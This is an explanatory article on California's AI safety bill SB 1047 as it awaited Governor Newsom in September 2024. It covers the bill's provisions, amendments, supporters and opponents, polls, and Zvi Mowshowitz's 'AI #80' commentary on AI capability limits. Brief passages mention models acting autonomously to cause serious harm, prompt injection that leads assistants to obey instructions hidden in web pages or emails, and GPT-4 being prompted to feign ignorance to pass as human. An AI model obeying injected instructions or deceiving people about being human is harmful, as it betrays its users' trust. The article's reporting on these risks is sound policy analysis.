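# SB 1047 on Governor Newsom's desk: the first week of September 2024 and Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #80"

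## What would SB 1047 have required, and why did its fate rest with one person?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. The state legislature passed it in the last days of August. On Thursday 5 September, it needed only the approval of Governor Gavin Newsom. He had until 30 September to decide and had not publicly said which way he leaned. He vetoed it on 29 September.

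Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced the bill in February. He called it a "commonsense measure" that would write into law what the big AI companies had already promised to do, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. In Sacramento, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help draft it and lobby for it. This bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit. They did not all want the same thing, and Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, an account from the supporters' side, credits Economic Security Project Action with the idea of a public computing cluster and describes some kind of deal that combined its wish list with the safety groups'.

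Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, publishes a long weekly survey of AI news with his own commentary. The edition for this week was "AI #80: Never Have I Ever". He thinks advanced AI could well kill everyone, he openly supported SB 1047, and he had already written a long guide to the bill that answered its critics. These views may bias his judgments of the bill's opponents. The bill's contents are easier to establish because the final text is public.

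### Which models, and which harms

Under that text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model counted as a "covered model" only if its training used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Summaries tended to mention only the cost. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *California's SB 1047 AI safety law awaits Gov. Newsom approval* (2024), for example, described requirements for models that cost over $100 million to train.

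A legal line of this kind, drawn at a number of operations, is a compute threshold, and 10^26 is hard to picture. The week's news supplied a yardstick. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had just brought online Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a headline that made the podcast notes for *xAI gets Colossal*. An H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. In practice chips spend much of a run waiting for data, so assume that 40% of the peak goes into useful work, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. Then:

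- 100,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second
- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

At 30% utilisation the same run takes 39 days, and at 50% it takes 23, so a company with one enormous machine could cross the threshold in roughly a month. Most models at the time were below it. Meta said that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model that summer, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

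The example run uses about 69 million chip-hours, so it would cost $100 million if an H100 rented for $1.44 an hour. Cloud companies generally charged more than that in 2024, so a model that met the compute threshold would nearly always have met the cost threshold too. The cost threshold mattered more for later years. From 2027, a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have reset the compute threshold annually, but the $100 million figure could change only with inflation. The agency therefore could not have extended the law to a $20 million model by lowering the compute threshold.

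Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations (about nine days on the xAI cluster), at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the full set of duties. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible for "covered model derivatives", such as plain copies and copies built into other software. This mattered most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. Read literally, the definition of a derivative includes smaller fine-tunes only if they cost more than $10 million, so it leaves out cheap fine-tuning, the obvious way to strip a model of its safeguards. This was probably a drafting error, since developers still had to plan for such modifications in their testing.

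The harms that counted were extreme. "Critical harm" meant one of the following, where a covered model or a derivative caused it or "materially enabled" it:

- someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that leads to mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and the model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
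- a model acting with little human supervision does damage on that same scale, through conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Biased hiring software, deepfakes and lost jobs fell outside the definition. So did harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a larger software system to which the model had not materially contributed. Under the exclusion for public information, a developer would not have been liable if its model repeated a chemistry textbook to a user who then poisoned someone with that information.

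### What a developer had to do

Most of the duties began before training. The developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by the kind of sophisticated attackers who work for governments. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its own control. A company that published its weights therefore did not have to shut down copies on other people's computers.

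The centre of the bill was the safety and security protocol, a written plan for testing the model and limiting its risks. The plan had to:

- be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it;
- lay out a procedure for testing whether the model, or modified versions of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- describe the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down.

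SB 1047 would have made senior staff responsible for carrying out the developer's safety protocol. The developer would have had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

Before releasing a model, the developer would also have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

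Under the bill, developers would have judged for themselves whether their models were safe enough, subject to a duty of "reasonable care", the standard used in negligence law. They would not have needed a licence or an official's approval, and the bill set no pass mark. A court reviewing a developer's judgment would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models. Because of that comparison, a careful company would have raised the standard for its rivals, while carelessness across the whole industry would have lowered it.

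Outside checks then followed:

- From 2026 each developer had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report.
- A chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance.
- Safety incidents had to reach the attorney general within 72 hours of discovery. These included theft of the weights, the failure of critical controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request, provided the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

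SB 1047 would also have forbidden developers to stop employees, contractors or unpaid advisers from reporting violations to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, or to punish them for doing so. The same protection would have applied to warnings about models too small for the rest of the law to cover, if an employee had reasonable cause to think that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who used it.

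The bill would also have required operators of computing clusters, chiefly cloud companies, to run checks similar to those banks run on new clients. When a customer bought enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to establish who the customer was and how it was paying, ask whether it meant to train such a model, and keep records for seven years.

### Penalties, the board and CalCompute

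The attorney general could sue over violations. For a violation that caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for any later violation. At $2 per chip per hour, the computing for the 29-day run above would cost about $139 million, so the maximum first penalty would be near $14 million. That is small compared with a harm of $500 million, but the attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and a court order to stop the conduct.

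A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance, including the new compute thresholds and the rules for audits. The governor would have appointed five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. Nobody with a financial stake in a regulated company could have served.

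CalCompute, the public computing cluster that Economic Security Project Action wanted, was the least certain part of the package. The bill would have created a 14-member consortium to design it, preferably within the University of California, but only if a later state budget provided the money.

### What Wiener gave up in August

Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, describes a state entity that would oversee the development of powerful models. This entity became the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator with its own staff. Wiener dropped the division in amendments that *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) dates to 15 August and attributes to advice from industry. The amended bill kept the Board of Frontier Models within an existing agency.

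The same amendments removed the penalty for perjury. Executives would still have signed safety statements, but they could no longer have been prosecuted under the act for false ones. Wiener also replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm with a duty of reasonable care, and added the $10 million floor for fine-tuned models.

The change with the largest practical effect was probably the new limit on enforcement before any harm had occurred. Under the earlier text, the attorney general could have sought penalties for a poor safety plan alone, which Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, had objected to. The final version allowed civil penalties against a developer only after actual harm or an imminent threat, but a judge could still have ordered a developer to fix a bad plan or hold back a release without either. This was a real but partial concession, because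 the published plans, audits and incident reports would have given the attorney general grounds to seek such an order early.

### The votes and the governor

The Senate had passed an earlier version on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly voted on 28 August. Reports that night gave the count as 41 to 9, while later ones gave 48 to 16, which matches the official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). The counts probably differ because members may add their votes after a result is announced, so long as the outcome stands, and 41 is a bare majority of the Assembly's 80 seats. A day later the Senate accepted the amended bill by 30 to 9, as Bustamante records, with more votes against it than in May even though Wiener had softened the text.

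The legislature formally presented the bill to Newsom at 3 p.m. on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), so it was not yet on his desk on 5 September. The delay did not change his deadline. California's constitution normally gives a governor twelve days to act on a bill, but the deadline is 30 September for bills that pass at the end of a two-year session and reach the governor that month. Newsom could sign the bill, veto it by returning it with his objections, or do neither, in which case it would become law without his signature.

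The legislature could in theory have overridden a veto, but Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #78*, two weeks before *AI #80*, that "they never override a veto". He added that the bill would almost certainly become law if Newsom wanted it to, and that the debate mattered only insofar as it influenced him. California's legislature had last overridden a governor more than four decades earlier. An override takes two-thirds of the members of each house, which is 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The Senate had passed the bill with 30 votes, but the Assembly had passed it with 48, six too few to override. Another 13 Assembly members had answered the roll that morning without voting on SB 1047, but six of them would have had to side with Wiener against a governor after being unwilling to side with him on the bill.

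## Who urged Newsom to sign or veto, and were their arguments sound?

Because an override was so unlikely, both sides wrote to Newsom, and several of the most important letters reached him before the Assembly voted.

### On record by the end of August

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist whom the press calls the "godmother of AI", attacked the bill in Fortune (2024) on 6 August. She called it "overly and arbitrarily restrictive" and said that good AI law must "empower open-source development". After the veto, Fortune (2024) reported that Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Its main investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against the bill.

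The supporters' best-known scientists replied a day later. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had shared a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks.

Opposition from Newsom's own party was probably harder for him to ignore. On 15 August, eight California Democrats in Congress asked him to veto the bill if it passed: Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, saw "very little public safety benefit" in it, according to Roll Call (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed" (Silicon Republic, *Nancy Pelosi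 latest to oppose California AI safety bill*, 2024). Politico had reported that Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* describes a radio interview in which Pelosi denied that this had anything to do with her position.

Two leading AI companies took different sides on 21 August. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Anthropic (2024), which in July had declined to support the bill without changes, told Newsom in a letter signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Supporters emphasized Anthropic's letter, but Amodei added that "we are not certain of this", listed several remaining complaints and did not ask Newsom to sign. He also blamed some of the opposition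 on the bill's backers, who he said had been slow to remove burdens that did little for safety.

Google and Meta each wrote letters opposing the bill. Elon Musk supported it in a post on 26 August, calling the matter a "tough call" but saying California should "probably" pass it. His company xAI could soon have trained a covered model on its new Colossus cluster, so he was backing duties that would have applied to his own company, though also to its rivals.

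### What Mowshowitz reported on 5 September

"AI #80" added fewer new endorsements than Mowshowitz's enthusiasm might suggest. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who cofounded Creative Commons, had published an article titled "Big Tech is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill", but he had already signed the August letter with Bengio and Hinton. His support still had some value as evidence, because he had spent much of his career defending the free sharing of creative work and software, which opponents said the bill would damage. Flo Crivello, the libertarian-leaning founder of the AI start-up Lindy, also declared his full support and urged worried people to read the bill's text.

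Sigal Samuel, Kelsey Piper and Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox that the industry wanted Newsom to veto the bill, while polls suggested that voters wanted the law and might punish him for a veto if an AI disaster followed. Mowshowitz summarised this dilemma as a choice about whether to cave to "deeply dishonest industry pressure". His charge of dishonesty fits some of the opponents' arguments much better than others.

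In an interview with Erik Torenberg and the economics writer Noah Smith, Amodei said that Wiener had adopted about 60% of the changes Anthropic proposed. Mowshowitz thought the figure was too low, but it is consistent with Anthropic's letter, which placed the amended bill "halfway" between the original and the company's preferred version. Amodei also dismissed threats to leave California as "just theater" and "negotiating leverage".

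His main worry had always been enforcement before any harm occurred. Mowshowitz criticized him for ignoring the obvious argument for it, that a penalty after a catastrophe comes too late. The criticism has force, because the bill's civil penalties were small compared with such a harm, and a company that had caused billions of dollars of damage might be unable to pay compensation. Anthropic feared that the attorney general would use the remaining power to seek early court orders against companies whose plans were merely unconventional.

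### The letters that came later in September

On Monday 9 September, current and former employees of AI companies published a statement supporting the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) counted around 120 signatories, while Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gave 113. The signatories warned of "expanded access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure" and wrote that companies could feasibly test for such dangers. Hinton signed, as did Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman systems before he resigned.

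Thirty-seven of the 113 signatories worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. They had something to lose by signing, and they knew how their companies tested models. But they were few. The 15 at OpenAI were around 1% of its staff, which then numbered well over a thousand.

Two days later the bill gained the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, and Fund Her, which helps elect progressive women. SAG-AFTRA had never backed an AI bill outside its own industry's concerns, according to Lovely's (2024) report for The Verge, *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*.

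The opponents' main petition was the *Open Letter* headed "Please Veto Senate Bill 1047". By 16 September it had 228 entries, at least four of them from people who had signed twice. The signatories included Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of the data company Databricks, and Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. LeCun signed as a New York University professor, although he was also Meta's chief AI scientist. Most of the rest were founders, engineers and investors, but some were academics or staff of free-market think tanks.

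On 24 September more than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures asked Newsom to sign. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign* (2024) quotes them reminding him, "We voted for you". Few of them could claim to know much about AI, but Newsom had political reasons to listen to them. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign, as Lovely noted, and others had backed him against the 2021 recall attempt.

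### Would it have harmed open-weight models and start-ups?

This was the opponents' most common argument, and much of it rested on a duty that was no longer in the bill. Li had objected to a "kill switch". Mark Lemley, a law professor, made a similar point in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, arguing that developers who publish their work cannot track every altered copy or guarantee that an off switch will work on it. But the California Legislature had limited the shutdown duty to models "controlled by a developer", as a reply to Li in AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter pointed out. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener cited this limit and the $10 million floor for fine-tuning as concessions to open-source developers.

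The duty to assess risk before release was a more serious obstacle. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close a customer's account. If it publishes the weights, users can train away the model's refusals, often cheaply, and the company cannot recall the copies. If a model could give substantial help with a biological weapon, a closed developer might have satisfied the bill with good safeguards, but a developer of open weights probably could not have released the model.

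So the bill did treat open release less favourably in practice, but only for models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and were above the threshold, which none of Meta's had reached. The opponents' better argument was that the bill would make companies too cautious. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at Nvidia, wrote under the veto petition that it would make it "far too risky" for large companies to publish weights. A company's lawyers might have advised against releasing a harmless model while nobody knew how a court would apply "reasonable care". It is impossible to tell from the bill's text alone how often that would have happened.

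The bill placed little direct burden on start-ups. It would have covered World Labs only if the company spent at least 43% of the $230 million it had raised on a single training run. Start-ups that relied on Meta's free models could have suffered if Meta had stopped publishing them, so that version of the complaint is fair. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, an industry coalition also objected, accurately, that CalCompute had shrunk to little more than a study.

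Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), writing to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August, added that someone in another state could publish a dangerous model and Californians could still download it. The argument is right about a determined foreign developer, who might have no offices or assets within the attorney general's reach. It is much weaker for Meta or Google, which could hardly stop doing business in California to avoid a safety plan.

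### Would companies have left California?

Kwon wrote that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Jeffrey Quesnelle, founder of the AI company Nous Research, said under the veto petition that he had already begun to move his offices.

Wiener answered that the bill would apply to any covered company doing business in California, wherever it was based. On that reading, a company could avoid the bill only by giving up its customers in California, the world's fifth-largest economy. Amodei had good reason to dismiss the threat to leave as theatre. Nous Research had even less to gain from moving, because it mostly fine-tuned other companies' models and was far too small to be covered. Moving to Texas would not protect it if Meta stopped publishing model weights.

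Kwon quoted Lofgren's more believable suggestion that companies might "simply not release models in California". Meta had said in July that it would withhold its next image-capable models from the European Union, citing uncertainty about the rules there. A company could do the same in California for a time, but that would have been costly and would not have exempted it from the bill if it still did other business in the state.

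### Should the law regulate models or their uses?

Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who had led AI research at Google, told KQED that the bill made "a fundamental mistake" by regulating the technology instead of harmful applications. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford neuroscientist, advised Newsom to "regulate use cases." A language model can help write a school essay or a computer virus, and its developer cannot foresee every use. On this view, the law should punish the person who makes the virus.

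Punishing people who misuse a model works well for fraud but badly for mass murder, because the threat of prison will not stop everyone who plans to kill thousands of people. By the time prosecutors could act, the victims would be dead. The bill also covered damage by a model acting with little human supervision, where there might be no malicious user to punish. For these harms, the developer is often the only party able to run tests and add safeguards in advance.

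Lofgren and Eshoo's stronger objection was that nobody yet knew how to do the tests properly. They called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and wanted lawmakers to control the physical tools for making weapons instead. They also wanted more attention to harms already under way, such as scams and sexual deepfakes. Physical controls would help against biological weapons but not against cyberattacks. The bill also left each developer to choose its own tests, which is roughly what Anthropic recommended for a young science. But an attorney general would still have had to decide whether those tests were good enough, with few experts to consult and hardly any precedent.

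### Was the bill a case of regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself, often to keep out competitors. Shivani Mitra of Nous Research called SB 1047 "an attempt at regulatory capture by powerful monopolies". But most of the supposed monopolies opposed the bill, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it exempted the smaller companies it would supposedly crush.

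Lofgren and Eshoo made the subtler argument that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies would have the most reason and money to influence the regulator. The conflict-of-interest rule for the Board of Frontier Models addressed part of this concern. But courts would have compared developers' plans, so the largest companies' practices would still have helped define reasonable care.

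The bill told courts to consider whether a developer's safety plan was better or worse than other developers' plans. Neil Chilson, of the free-market Abundance Institute, predicted that developers would therefore copy one another and that safety practices would stop changing. He overstated this a little, because courts could also find that a different plan was better, and none of the comparisons was conclusive. But a company would have found a new, untested method harder to defend than a familiar one.

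Opponents also accused supporters of wanting to profit from the bill. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored it, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had cofounded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses and might have gained business from mandatory audits. This was a real conflict of interest, and Hendrycks gave up his stake in July 2024.

### State or federal law?

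OpenAI rested almost its whole case on this question. Kwon argued that weapons risks were a national security matter, that federal agencies had the experts, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow American companies down. Wiener replied the same day, in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". That is nearly true, since Kwon objected to state officials enforcing the bill but did not dispute the testing, the audits or the safety plans.

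Kwon was right in principle that one national law would be better. Many of the bill's supporters agreed but doubted that one was coming. Gandhi described Congress as "mired in gridlock" in *Setting the Record Straight*, the reply to the House Democrats from Encode Justice, a sponsor of the bill. Anthropic also feared that Congress would not act in time. The bill would not have blocked a national law, since its final provisions gave way wherever federal law overrode them. It also told developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute.

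That institute, a new body within the Department of Commerce, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August, the day after the Assembly vote, to test their major new models before and after release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "it's important that this happens at the national level".

Mowshowitz read this as a dig at SB 1047. He welcomed the agreements but told Altman to "call me back when this is codified", or when every major company had joined and the arrangement was enforceable. The agreements were voluntary, the institute could not block a release, and Google, Meta and xAI had signed nothing similar. He also accused Altman of inconsistency, because OpenAI supported AB 3211, a California bill on labelling AI-generated media. That accusation was unfair, because Kwon's letter had expressly left deepfakes to the states.

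The testing did go ahead. The institute and its British counterpart examined a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its emphasis from safety towards security and American competitiveness. The agreements with the companies survived the change of government, and the voluntary testing was useful. That September OpenAI said the centre's staff had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI then fixed.

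The rest of Kwon's federal programme did badly. He had cited President Biden's executive order on AI as a sign of progress, but President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, five months after the letter. Kwon had also named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, one of which would have established the institute in law. All three died when that Congress ended in January 2025. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law requiring safety tests for the most advanced models, so the supporters were right to be pessimistic on this point.

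### What did the public think?

Each side had a poll that supported its position. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, ran three polls of Californians, according to Wikipedia's article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Its pollsters told people that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Roughly six or seven in ten supported it. The description was broadly accurate, but it didn't mention any costs, and few people would oppose appropriate precautions against catastrophe.

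A poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against. The Chamber told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency to determine how AI models could be developed, impose large fines on companies that disobeyed bureaucrats, and risk jobs leaving the state. It gave them no argument for the bill. The agency it described was a distorted version of the abandoned Frontier Model Division, and the question left out the limits on when the state could fine a developer.

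In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors listed "77% of California voters" among the members of their coalition without naming the poll. The figure appears to come from David Binder Research, which the Center for AI Safety had hired to ask Californians about a proposal to make companies test AI models for safety risks. Agreeing with that idea shows much weaker support than joining a campaign for a particular bill, with its audits, thresholds and penalties.

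The polls are decent evidence that Californians liked the idea of mandatory safety testing, but poor evidence that many had a view on SB 1047 or would have remembered a veto at the next election. Mowshowitz accused the Chamber's pollsters of outright lying, but he also doubted his own side's numbers, wondering how much anyone should conclude from polls on a subject most voters gave little thought.

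## What did "Never Have I Ever" say about the limits of AI, and has it held up?

Many of the arguments over SB 1047 depended on how capable AI would become. Someone who expected models to stay roughly as they were in 2024 had little reason to want safety plans for mass-casualty attacks. Mowshowitz opened "AI #80" with this disagreement, asking whether AI would ever make art, do all of a programmer's work, take every job or kill everyone.

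### The argument behind "never"

His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Somebody says that AI will never do a particular thing, such as write a good novel.
2. People can do it, so a sufficiently capable AI could do it too.
3. The claim can therefore be true only if AI's general capabilities level off before they reach that point.
4. If they do level off soon, nobody yet knows how much engineers could still get out of existing models.

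Mowshowitz thought that most people who say "never" assume, without noticing, that AI progress will level off. At the extreme, they treat AI as able to do only what it already does. When it does something new, they add that one thing to the list of what it can do and otherwise keep the same view.

This is a good answer to anyone who points at a current model's mistakes and calls them permanent. But the second step is close to true by definition, since an AI that can do anything can write a novel. The step also includes no date, so someone who expects slow or uneven progress can accept it and still doubt that AI will write a good novel by 2030. The argument also covers only ability. An AI might be able to do a job that employers don't give it, or write books that nobody wants to read.

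Mowshowitz gave novels as an example. He suspected that the models of 2024 could already write them with enough fine-tuning and careful prompting, but that nobody bothered because there was little demand and it was easier to wait for better models. Length was no longer much of an obstacle, since Anthropic had just launched Claude for Enterprise, which could take in 500,000 tokens (fragments of words) at once, enough for several novels.

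### Could AI make art?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang had just published an essay in the New Yorker titled "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art". He argued that art comes from making many choices. The writer of a ten-thousand-word story makes about ten thousand, while a person who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred and leaves the rest to the program. He added that ChatGPT does not really use language, because it has no feelings or desires.

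Mowshowitz called the claim in the title "absurd wishcasting", arguing that a sufficiently advanced AI could do anything, including make art. He also asked whether a Buddha who claimed to feel and desire nothing would fail to use language.

One of his readers replied that Chiang was really asking whether the person who writes the prompt is an artist. On that reading, if two people made identical pictures, one in Photoshop and one with a prompt, only the first would have made art. Another reader accepted the question but disagreed with Chiang's answer, saying that people who prompt seriously make many choices, often generating ten versions and revising as they go. Chiang's essay had allowed for this, describing how the film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images to arrive at 20 for an exhibition. Chiang objected that companies sell these tools on the promise of little effort,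 and he repeated the objection that December in Michigan Public's *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas* (2024).

He later went further in an interview with Erickson (2025), *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, where he imagined a machine that produces a profoundly moving picture at every press of a button. He thought nobody could respond to each picture as they would to Picasso's Guernica, because they would know that another was one press away. In his view, part of a painting's value lies in what the viewer knows about how somebody came to make it.

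No improvement in AI could refute that, so Mowshowitz's argument doesn't address it. But it also isn't a prediction about what AI can do, although Chiang's title sounded like one.

### Passing for human

Conversation that people could not tell from a human's was once a common example of what computers could not do. In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which.

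"AI #80" discussed a simpler version of the Turing test, from Jones and Bergen's 2024 paper *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. The study randomly assigned 500 online participants to five groups. One group played the human witnesses. Each person in the other four groups spent five minutes questioning a single witness, which was either a human, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%.

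The researchers counted GPT-4's 54% as a pass because it was statistically no different from chance. That definition is generous, because interrogators recognised real people significantly more often, so they could still detect some difference between GPT-4 and a person.

GPT-4 also had help from its instructions, which were to play a young, sassy person who spelled badly, was poor at maths and wasn't trying very hard to convince anyone. Mowshowitz accepted the trick as fair but thought the result might overstate the model's ability, since interrogators had no reason to expect an AI to act ignorant on purpose.

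The same researchers released a harder test in 2025 and published it in a journal the next year. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each interrogator talked to a human and a machine side by side and chose which was human. This removed the main weakness of the earlier design, because a machine could now reach 50% only by seeming at least as human as the real people. Across 1,023 games with students and online workers, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the human 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 56% of the time. Without detailed instructions to adopt a persona, the two models were chosen 36% and 38% of the time, respectively, compared with 23% for ELIZA.

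Five minutes is short, so the researchers repeated the test with 15-minute conversations. GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama won 56%, while ELIZA's win rate fell to 17%.

Anyone who said a machine would never pass the Turing test was wrong, as Mowshowitz's argument would predict. But passing meant less than people had expected. In the five-minute games, only about 12% of interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning, and most paid attention to style, small talk and personality. Bergen concluded in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". The models' success matters less for whether machines think than for fraud, where a scammer may need only a short, convincing chat.

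### Would people put AI in charge?

Timothy Lee, a technology journalist, thought AI chief executives and AI scientists were implausible because people would not give them the authority. Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, suspected that he really doubted how capable AI would become. Mowshowitz agreed with her, arguing that if AI made much better and faster decisions than people, companies that kept humans in charge would lose to companies that didn't. Lee denied that the central disagreement was over how capable AI would become.

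Lee had a point, because the law and a company's owners also decide who runs it. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be human. But a human director can approve whatever an AI recommends, and competition might reward directors who do so quickly. People could then keep their formal authority long after they stopped using it.

Honeycomb, a start-up's product, was an early example of AI that could program on its own. In the week of "AI #80", it set a record by solving 22.06% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test built from real faults in open-source software. It sometimes worked for over an hour on a single fix. Mowshowitz took the record as a sign that such agents were steadily improving.

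But Honeycomb failed on more than three-quarters of the problems. It could not have run a company, so its results could not show whether Lee doubted AI's abilities or people's willingness to rely on them.

### Five obstacles to a useful assistant

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, made a different kind of sceptical argument in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* (2024). They named five obstacles to turning a capable model into a product ordinary people would use: cost, reliability, privacy, safety and security, and the user interface. Mowshowitz rejected the title because he thought OpenAI and Anthropic were still trying to build gods and were selling products on the way. He then addressed each obstacle.

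He was most dismissive about cost. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves reported that the price of a given level of capability had fallen more than a hundredfold in 18 months. GPT-3.5 had cost $20 per million tokens, and the more powerful GPT-4o mini cost 15 cents. They still cared about cost because a developer can improve accuracy by running a model many times, so cheaper models mean more attempts for the same money.

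Reliability was the harder problem. In their example, a travel agent that books the right destination 90% of the time is capable but useless, and the methods that reach 90% may not reach 100%. Long tasks require greater reliability at each step. If a booking takes ten steps and an AI gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes only about 90% of bookings. To complete 99.9%, it must get each step right 99.99% of the time.

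Mowshowitz replied that developers could get as much reliability as they were willing to pay for, at least on well-defined tasks. One way is to have the AI try several times, which works if somebody can tell which attempt was right. An AI that succeeds nine times in ten will fail three independent attempts in a row only once in a thousand, but mistakes by the same model are often not independent. Retrying also doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone, such as booking the wrong non-refundable flight.

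He also said that people are unreliable and that an AI assistant would soon match a human one. A reader disagreed, arguing that people are very reliable at the work they actually do and that the technology industry underestimates how much this matters. American drivers, for instance, cover roughly 80 million miles per road death.

Narayanan and Kapoor warned that an assistant needs access to sensitive material such as emails, and that keeping the data on the user's device does not resolve the privacy concern. Mowshowitz could not see what more they wanted, since most people already gave such data to Google or Apple. One of his readers explained that software on a person's phone can still act against them, for example by reporting them to someone.

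The two sides disagreed less about security. Both worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and an AI assistant obeys them. Mowshowitz considered attacks like this the main unsolved problem for many uses.

He expected new Google and Apple products to bring better voice assistants within weeks. He was too optimistic about Apple, which in March 2025 postponed the more capable Siri it had announced in June 2024.

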